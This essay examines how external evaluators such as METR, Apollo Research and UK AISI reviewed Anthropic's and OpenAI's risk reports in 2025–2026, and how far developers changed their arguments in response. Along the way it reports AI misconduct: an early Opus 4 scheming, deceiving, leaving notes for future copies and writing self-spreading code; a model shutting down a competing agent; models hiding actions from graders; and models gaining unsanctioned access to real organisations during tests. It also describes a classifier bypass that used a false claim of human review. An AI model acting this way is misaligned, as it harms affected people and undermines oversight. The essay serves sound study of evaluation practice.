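METR's work with Anthropic is the longest public record of one evaluator reviewing one developer's safety arguments. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The two organisations broadly agreed about the level of risk from the first review, so they had little room to converge on it. They settled some facts and improved the written case, but METR's main doubt, about whether Anthropic's tests would reveal a misaligned model, grew between the first two reviews.

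Three of the reviews cover misalignment, including sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The other two cover automated research and development (R&D), which could bring dangerous advances much sooner if AI systems become good enough at research.

| Review | METR's conclusion | Main issues | What changed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk is very low | Tests and monitoring may miss hidden aims | Issues fell from 23 to 12 between drafts | Anthropic checked METR's text and altered nothing |
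| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Risk is very low but not negligible | Alignment assessment may miss misbehaviour | Anthropic sent METR a revised report | METR reviewed both versions |
| May 2026: automated R&D with Opus 4.6 | Risk is very low, but the report doesn't establish this | Weak staff survey, one miscounted answer | METR expected revisions, but still found the evidence inadequate | METR reviewed the original and the expected changes |
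| 20 October 2026: misalignment in newer models | Apparently, risk is low | Questions about method | Minor changes to METR's wording and methods | Anthropic could veto or redact, and redacted nothing |
| 5 November 2026: automated R&D with newer models | Risk was low, but models may have crossed a warning threshold | Whether AI was already speeding up research | Anthropic promised its own analysis | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed much of the key evidence from a companion study |

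### Ten weeks of drafts

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1. The report considered nine ways a model could do serious damage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or slowing down safety research. Anthropic argued that all nine were unlikely because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

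METR received a draft on 20 August and published its review on 28 October. It graded each objection as minor (very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion), significant (making an individual claim meaningfully less certain) or critical (probably affecting the main conclusion). The published review contains nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier version had 17 minor and six significant issues.

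Anthropic dealt with more than 11 of the original 23 issues, since some of the final 12 were new. It dealt with some by revising its report and others by answering METR in conversation or in writing. METR doesn't say how many were handled each way, so the drop from 23 to 12 doesn't mean Anthropic accepted 11 criticisms. The drop is good evidence that the two sides worked through the details, but weaker evidence that their views changed.

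The remaining objections were mostly about reasoning. Anthropic had argued, for example, that a misaligned model would gain little by hiding its abilities, because people would give a model that seemed less capable less important work and therefore fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that such a model might prefer to go unnoticed until a better opportunity came. More data about Opus 4 wouldn't easily settle this, since the answer depends on the preferences of a hypothetical misaligned model.

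METR didn't form all its opinions independently. Soon after sending the draft, Anthropic shared a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job includes criticising the company's safety arguments. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. This gave METR more information, but an outsider can't tell which objections METR would have thought of without the internal critics.

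METR couldn't directly verify the figures in some material it considered important to its assessment. It asked Anthropic to summarise redacted material on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic added to the public report that it had shown METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, which is the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Readers of the final report learned that this evidence existed but had to trust both organisations about what it showed.

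### How one question corrected a safety claim

Early in the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR needed to make but couldn't easily check. For example, METR had to assume that nobody had trained the model to quietly do worse at dangerous tasks, that METR knew about any surprising new abilities, and that the model hadn't tried to mislead its testers at any point in training. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5.

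Several assumptions concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but monitoring is only useful if the model doesn't learn to leave those signs out. For instance, a model penalised in training for writing about cheating may stop writing about it but continue to cheat. METR calls this kind of influence "training pressure" on the model's reasoning.

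Anthropic first answered that the training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the risk report and published information about the problem in the system card for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It also suggested steps to reduce the pressure in future models, which METR found promising.

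This is the clearest case in the record of a review changing what Anthropic believed. METR could hardly have found the mistake without Anthropic's help, and Anthropic reported an answer that weakened its own argument. METR therefore has a reason to trust Anthropic's honesty, but also a reason not to rely on its first answers, since Anthropic can be honestly wrong about its own training process.

Agreeing about the training pressure didn't bring the two sides closer on the larger question. The agreement supported one of METR's three significant issues, that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue misaligned goals without writing about them. METR still thought this was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

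METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose beliefs didn't substantially conflict with the company's answers. One interview is a weak check, because if one in five of the relevant employees had known of a serious problem, METR would have had an 80% chance of missing it by interviewing one at random. Interviews are also better at exposing deliberate misrepresentation than errors that everyone shares. An employee who believed the training pressure was negligible would have confirmed Anthropic's mistaken answer in good faith.

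### Could the tests miss a misaligned model?

METR's most persistent objection is that Anthropic's alignment assessments may not be sensitive enough to find misalignment. In 2025 it pointed out that a model could learn through training to recognise a test without reasoning about it in words. To support its methods, Anthropic had cited exercises in which auditors found a fault that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought this was weak evidence because the fault was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it didn't show that the auditors would notice a rare or subtle one.

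By March 2026, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about evaluation awareness, which METR again thought might have weakened the results, this time for Opus 4.6. METR also had some examples of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. They were not severe, but because of them METR thought that similar behaviour might remain undiscovered. It recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

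METR's position had hardened, but this isn't entrenchment, because METR had new evidence and had specified work that would address its doubts. The two sides still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. They disagreed about how far the alignment assessment could support that conclusion.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed it separately from the 11 February version. Judging by the summaries, the revision didn't change METR's view much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, describes the evidence as generally clear but sometimes in need of more analysis. METR used the same words about the March version.

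Some of METR's concerns have counterparts in Anthropic's next misalignment report. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes evaluations of its automated monitoring, which METR had recommended in 2025. Under limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes, though admitting this is much easier than running an experiment that removes the limitation. METR had raised this problem, but so had Apollo and UK AISI, which both met it when they tested Opus 4.6. The headings therefore show that Anthropic addressed the subject, but not that METR persuaded it to.

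The August report relies on more than testing. Anthropic gives four reasons why severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere would be unlikely to arise or to go unnoticed: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training that the new models received, and the alignment assessment. If METR is right to doubt the assessment, the other three still provide some evidence, but they can't fully replace it, because Anthropic says two of them make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

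Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent harm from misaligned AI systems, is more sceptical of alignment assessments. Its argument borrows a framework from METR, in which a model can cause a catastrophe only if it has the means, a motive and an opportunity. Before a release, a developer bases its belief that the model lacks a motive partly on an expectation that the way it trained the model makes misalignment unlikely, and partly on the alignment assessment. The assessment should make the developer more confident only if it would catch most misaligned models. This requires that the model can't evade detection, and that training hasn't made bad behaviour harder to see without removing it.

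METR and Redwood Research both start from the problem in the earlier example of a test that misaligned models usually pass. METR still accepted the conclusion, but with less confidence because the assessment was weak. Redwood Research asks how much the assessment contributes to the case at all. If it contributes very little, the developer has only its original expectation about motive, plus whatever it can show about means and opportunity.

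In 2025 METR could accept a weak assessment because there was strong evidence that Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage, even if it had harmful goals. That reassurance doesn't hold for a more capable model, so the same doubt about the assessment becomes more serious even if neither side changes its view of it. If METR objects more forcefully when reviewing a newer model, it may simply be responding to the model's greater abilities.

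### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

In May 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field. But METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had been able to rely only on that evidence.

The main problem was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees thought a model could do a certain job, up to about 17% of all employees could still think so, at the 95% confidence level. A coarse option such as "below 50%" would combine people who thought something almost impossible with people who thought it nearly as likely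 as not.

A larger survey would still have depended on employees' ability to judge how much AI helps them, and METR had reason to doubt that ability from its own research. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had cut the time they spent on tasks by about 20%, but the tools had increased it by about 19%.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. This would hardly affect the statistics. In the invented example, having 15 answers instead of 16 would only raise the upper limit from 17% to 18%. But outsiders can find this sort of mistake only if they see the raw data, because the published summary doesn't reveal it.

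METR also objected to the structure of the argument. Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, and METR thought this missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it replaced researchers. Even a perfect survey about full automation wouldn't have addressed that possibility. METR recommended that Anthropic also report measures that would give earlier warning of AI progress.

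METR reviewed both Anthropic's original report and the changes it expected Anthropic to make. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the updated version of METR's review, still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion, even with those changes.

METR published separate reviews of an original and a revised report in March and May, which makes this kind of comparison possible. If it had reviewed only the revised version, readers might have thought that Anthropic had presented a better case from the start. If it had published only the original review, it might have seemed to criticise mistakes that Anthropic had since corrected. METR recommends reading the original review in both cases, because it covers what Anthropic first submitted. Separate reviews also prevent a developer from making a criticism look mistaken by quietly fixing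 the passage it refers to.

### What an uneventful release can show

METR's agreement in March and May depended partly on events after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. In March, METR said it was more confident because people had used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. In May, it cited its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

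This was sensible, because an evaluator shouldn't ignore evidence just because the developer didn't supply it. But it makes the two organisations' agreement weaker evidence that Anthropic's arguments had persuaded METR, because they could have reached the same conclusion even if METR had learned nothing from the reports.

An uneventful release also can't help anyone decide whether to release that model, since the evidence arrives afterwards. The absence of incidents is more informative about some dangers than others. If Opus 4.6 could easily have automated a field of research, some of its users would probably have noticed, but a model that was waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm might produce no incidents for months. And if Anthropic uses a model only internally, people outside the company can't learn anything about it this way.

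Even incidents that have already happened can go unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

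The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, two months before METR called that model's deployment uneventful. METR's statement was accurate because it was about public use, and the incident occurred in a test. Still, the incident shows that a clean record depends heavily on whether somebody is looking for problems. METR had made this point in October 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, if it wanted to cite the absence of incidents as evidence.

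Some people cite the discovery as a point in favour of outside review, with some justification, although METR didn't find the incident. Anthropic's staff found it because they had to prepare transcripts for METR to read. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A company could search this thoroughly without an evaluator, but Anthropic did so only after preparing the transcripts for METR.

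### From "very low" to "low"

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026), the reasons included how models behaved in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one test, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a competitor. Models also hid undesirable actions from the people or systems grading them.

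The new rating applies to different models, so it does not necessarily mean that Anthropic moved towards METR, which had been warning that the evidence for safety was weaker than it looked. Anthropic could have judged Mythos 5 more dangerous without changing its view of Opus 4.6. The company also thought the evidence could plausibly still support "very low", so the change was a cautious choice between neighbouring labels.

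METR reviewed this part of the report on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR's 2025 review had also used the checklist, written answers and an interview. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, apparently sums up the review as questioning the report's methods but affirming that the risk is low.

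METR's wording may have moved up the risk scale together with Anthropic's. One explanation is that both were responding to more capable and worse-behaved models. Another is that an evaluator who starts from a developer's rating will accept it unless something is badly wrong. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the labels are imprecise. In the opening summary of its 2025 review, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", but later in the review it agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was "very low". METR evidently didn't treat these as different verdicts, so its use of "low" a year later doesn't show that it had become more worried.

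Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its check. They made minor changes in response to its feedback, mostly to wording, and improved some of their methodology.

### More access, more redactions

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best one to compare with an earlier review because it covers the same subject as the May review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

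This time METR had access to much more than the report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing, and had interviewed researchers. METR used this access for a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. As quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

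In May, METR objected that Anthropic's argument ignored acceleration short of full automation. By November, METR was measuring that acceleration with Anthropic's internal data. McCandlish wrote that this work had begun earlier in the year, so the May review may not have prompted it. Still, the new evidence was a better response to METR's objection than a rewritten paragraph would have been. It also supported the objection, because METR found that AI was already speeding up the work of training models, though it couldn't yet make the most important contributions on its own.

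The evidence also seems to have changed minds at METR. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. McCandlish responded to the study by writing that many of its conclusions matched his own, although he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. This is the closest the record comes to showing convergence, and it came from sharing internal data. Contact made METR more concerned about the pace of AI development, whereas people worried about capture might expect it to make an evaluator more relaxed.

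The remaining disagreement was about what Anthropic's thresholds meant and whether its models had passed them. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company appeared to have already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to the threshold. The August report's contents list includes an updated threshold for automated AI R&D, so the threshold itself had changed since the report that METR reviewed in May. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree about the speed of research and still disagree about whether it required Anthropic to change what it did.

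People outside the two organisations have much less evidence than METR had. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish admitted that "We redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the causes of the speedup could increase the risks METR was worried about.

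That argument is serious because a public explanation of how to speed up AI research would be useful to every competitor. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which has commercial reasons to keep the same information secret. Readers can't weigh these considerations without seeing the redacted passages. METR helped them as far as it could by providing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

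The publication terms were better than those of the October review in one respect. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. Yet Anthropic could have blocked the October review completely, and it appeared without redactions. The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a developer is, because Anthropic had less to protect in a short review based on a single report than in a study full of confidential data about its research.

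### Agreement, trust and an unfavourable review

METR has endorsed Anthropic's overall rating in at least four of the five reviews, and apparently in all five. An independent evaluator would be expected to do this if the risk was low each time, but a captured evaluator would do it too. METR's criticism in May and its doubts about the R&D threshold in November are evidence against capture. They don't rule out the milder problem that METR criticises individual arguments freely but hesitates to reject the overall rating.

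Anthropic's conduct after the unfavourable review in May is encouraging evidence of trust. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that METR staff were starting to receive employee-like access, and by November METR had published a study based on far deeper access to Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic evidently didn't punish METR for its criticism. But McCandlish's "earlier in the year" could mean that the two had arranged the study before May. Anthropic's chief executive was also publicly calling for outside evaluators by autumn, so excluding the best-known one would have been awkward.

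Anthropic also didn't have to accept a reviewer chosen by anyone else. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, can request an external review of a risk report. It hadn't done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A review requested by the trust might depend less on the goodwill of the managers who wrote the report.

In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform. This would make future agreement between the two easier to interpret. If METR also made predictions, comparing the two sets could reveal a change of mind that words like "low" and "very low" are too vague to record.

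## Do other evaluators and developers show the same pattern?

METR and Anthropic settled some facts and agreed on the overall rating, but still disagreed about how much the tests could prove. Other evaluators and developers have mostly followed the same pattern. Developers fix faults and correct tests when outsiders point them out, but they seldom change the standard they use to judge the results.

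### Outside reviewers and OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone can download and modify. A company can't recall such a model or add safeguards to it later, and an attacker can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI therefore tried to do what an attacker might, training the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High", the level of capability at which its Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards.

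While the work was under way, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method. It gave them a draft of the paper, details of the training data, results from an earlier model and a one-hour session with the researchers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent and two of the other ten.

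METR (2025) published its own account that October. It had made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It counted five of the urgent ones as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed. OpenAI took up five of METR's seven suggestions for getting the best performance out of the model, but only two of its six suggestions for additional tests.

The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a fault in that test could have decided whether a model counted as High. METR asked for robustness checks. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran every model, and built a second test from 52 laboratory procedures that were not available online. All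 the models also scored below the expert threshold on the new test, so the case for a rating below High depended less on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI explained why it had declined three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted every evaluation to give the model several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
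- The third was a comparison with closed models that counted their refusals as zero. OpenAI expected to learn little from it, because in past testing closed models had rarely refused the harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

The first and third replies are predictions about what an experiment would show, so a reviewer who doubted them could ask OpenAI to run the experiment. The second is about where the line should be, and that argument continued after the review.

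METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI described a holistic process that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. METR therefore could not tell how close the model had come to High, or whether OpenAI would apply the same thresholds to the next model. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, including a clarification of the criteria, while METR's figures add up to eight, probably because OpenAI did not disclose the thresholds.

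OpenAI's improvements to the tests are a fair example of what Longino calls uptake, but its review rules excluded the largest question, which was whether releasing the model was a good idea. Nobody asked METR about that, and recommendations had to be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days. The two organisations could have disagreed completely about acceptable risk without the review showing it.

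METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR changed no conclusions but made one material edit. It removed a reference to differences between an earlier draft of the paper and the published version, which it had used to describe OpenAI's response on the criteria. OpenAI asked for the removal because it considers drafts confidential. The comparison might have shown readers whether OpenAI had changed its mind or only its wording.

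### Apollo's advice against an early Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave Anthropic much blunter advice in 2025. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and found that the model "schemes and deceives at such high rates" that Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card that May, and Fortune (2025) reported it. *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude* (Wiggers, 2025) gives examples of what Apollo saw. The model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading viruses. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, and many of its test scenarios were extreme.

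Anthropic did not dispute the observations. Its *System Card* (2025) reports that the company's own tests of early versions found similar behaviour, and attributes much of it to excessive obedience. These versions followed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that specifies how a model should behave in a particular product. Many of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, so an overly obedient model would lie if lying helped. Anthropic trained the model further to correct this before release, and restored some training data it had left out by mistake.

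Apollo did not test the final model. Anthropic had not repeated Apollo's tests on it either, but was fairly confident from its own similar tests that the fix had dealt with the most serious concerns. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic received such a warning and then did not hire Apollo again to test the final version.

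Anthropic followed Apollo's advice literally, in that it never released the version Apollo had warned about. That left open whether an explanation of the fault and in-house tests were enough, or whether the model should also have had to pass the tests it had failed. Anthropic's explanation was plausible but incomplete. In a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said early versions sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI, probably because they had been trained on published transcripts from research into deception. Making a model less obedient would not necessarily remove behavior it had learned from those transcripts.

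Repeating Apollo's tests would have been an easy way to check this. A good result would have been less informative than the original bad one, because the final model might have recognised the tests, but another bad result would have shown that Anthropic's fix had not worked.

Anthropic also added stricter safeguards to the release as a precaution, which it called ASL-3. These mainly protect against people stealing the model or using it to make weapons. They would do little about the scheming that worried Apollo.

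The case looks better as evidence of trust. Anthropic published a warning it could have withheld, and by early 2026 Apollo was testing another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had wanted only flattering evaluations, it would not have asked Apollo back. But the terms had not clearly improved, since Apollo again received an early version.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. An external evaluator might need a developer's goodwill to stay in business, but neither company needed the other's. Each did have a commercial reason to make its rival look bad, and each decided what to test.

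*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety evaluations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI focused on whether Claude followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to get around its safeguards, made things up or schemed.

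Anthropic's team concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned at least as well as Claude overall. This praise is credible because Anthropic had nothing to gain from it. The team was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with misuse.

The companies' ideas of safe behaviour differed most visibly over what a model should do when unsure. OpenAI tested the models on factual questions without web search. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of them, as iAfrica reported, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more and were wrong more often. OpenAI (2025) credited Claude with recognising its own uncertainty, but objected that so many refusals made it less useful.

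Both companies could accept all these numbers and still rank the models differently. For example, OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 23.4% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, so it declined only 1.6%. A hypothetical cautious model declines 70% of the questions and gets half of the rest right. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a wrong answer carries a penalty.

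| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | Cautious model, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 15 |
| 0.14 points | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 point | −51.6 | 0 |

The cautious model is better if a wrong answer does more than about a seventh as much harm as a correct one does good. The harm may be below that threshold for someone brainstorming ideas to check later, but it is far above it for a nurse looking up a dose. This is the problem of inductive risk again. The two companies had given errors different weight, and testing each other's models revealed that difference but didn't resolve it.

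There is little sign that the exercise changed either company's standard. OpenAI noted in its report that GPT-5 made things up less often, but the model had come out three weeks earlier, so the published results can't have prompted the improvement. In September, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that most tests teach models to guess because they give no credit for admitting uncertainty. That argument moves towards Claude's side of the question, but it appeared so soon after the exercise that the researchers had probably reached it independently.

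The exercise also shows that trust can be narrow, since the two companies cooperated on testing while in open dispute about business. Earlier that August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from using its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Anthropic's team expected closely coordinated work like this exercise to remain "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

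### Chemical and biological weapons

SecureBio piloted an outside review of an Anthropic risk report on a subject about which companies can publish very little. A forum post, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, cites SecureBio's report as a model. It recommends that an assessor see all the non-public data behind the developer's conclusion, get answers to follow-up questions and then publish a judgement of the risk. The post does not give SecureBio's verdict or Anthropic's reply, so the pilot is better evidence that SecureBio got access than that either side persuaded the other.

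The same post offers a useful comparison, because its authors worked only from public evidence. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that this was likely, but they thought the evidence was thin in three places:

- Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.
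- On a task about designing RNA sequences, the model may have had too small a budget. It could use a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50, while two or three hours of a specialist's time would cost $300 to $750.
- No outside organisation appeared to have checked the conclusion, although Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers.

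This verdict is similar to the one METR (2026) reached in May on automated research, when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had no access to lose and no colleagues at Anthropic to please. So when an evaluator endorses a low rating but criticises the reasoning, contact with the developer has not necessarily made it more lenient.

However, outsiders cannot detect some problems without inside access. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that contractors' conversations with its models had run without its biological weapons filters for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as more serious than the rise in the misalignment rating, which got most of the press coverage. Public tests of the models would not have exposed the gap, because ordinary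 customers' filters were separate. Anthropic also reworded its weapons threshold in that report, so anyone comparing its conclusions over time has to check that they are based on equivalent thresholds.

### Government testers

Government testers have had the clearest success with faults that a developer can reproduce and repair. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked the classifiers that block dangerous requests to Claude. They found, for example, that they could get past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic patched the weakness. Both sides wanted the classifiers to work, and each could check a proposed fix by trying the attack again.

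The same thing happened when UK AISI found that Claude refused to help with some safety research. Anthropic acted on the finding before releasing Opus 4.6 in 2026. In both cases, the developer accepted that the behaviour was a fault as soon as it saw it.

Later in 2026, an incident led UK AISI to change its own methods. During its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI called this the clearest real-world sign of dangerous autonomy and deception it had seen arise without specific prompting. It also explained that the models had not escaped from a closed environment, because it had deliberately given them internet access. With that access and the developers' cybersecurity filters off, the test conditions differed from those customers encounter.

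UK AISI raised that last point itself before a developer could object. It also defended the set-up as common practice for measuring a model's maximum capabilities. The incident nevertheless prompted it to change its evaluation protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. Evaluators and developers have more reason to trust each other when they correct their own mistakes in public.

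In late September UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such an attack reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Simulation protects bystanders, but a developer could also object that a model may do things it would not do elsewhere if it identifies the setting as a probable simulation.

Developers have disputed governments' testing methods more openly than particular test results. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to UK AISI but repeatedly objected that British and American testers use different methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The complaint is reasonable, because if one government reports that a model is more dangerous than the other does, the developer can't easily tell whether the difference comes from the model or the tests. But if testers everywhere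 used identical tests, any fault would affect all their results, and developers would have a single target to train for. The two governments could share some tasks to make their results comparable and keep the rest separate.

A government can also affect a release in ways that a nonprofit can't. In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 early in the week and withdrew both by Friday. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) describes this as part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over how the company managed its releases. Whatever the cause, better tests alone would not resolve a dispute over who may decide when a model is released.

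### Comparing the disputes

Sorting the cases by what the parties disagreed about, instead of by who they were, makes the pattern easier to see.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What the developer changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model or safeguard does | Government testers got past Anthropic's classifiers | Patched the weakness | Undiscovered weaknesses |
| Whether a test is sound | METR questioned ProtocolQA | Corrected the test, reran the models and added another | Most of the additional tests METR wanted |
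| How much evidence is enough | Apollo warned about an early Opus 4 | Retrained the model and ran its own tests | Apollo did not test the final version |
| Where the risk threshold lies | METR asked what counts as High | Clarified some wording | OpenAI kept the thresholds private |
| What counts as good behaviour | OpenAI and Anthropic weighed refusals against false answers | Nothing clearly due to the exercise | Each company's own standard |

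The first two rows describe work that a team can finish in a few days or weeks, with results an outsider can check. The changes in later rows could delay a release, limit the company's later decisions or require a different product. Developers may therefore resist these changes because they are more disruptive, not only because the disagreements are deeper. The gpt-oss review can't be used to separate the two explanations, because OpenAI ruled out from the start any recommendations that would take a long time to carry out.

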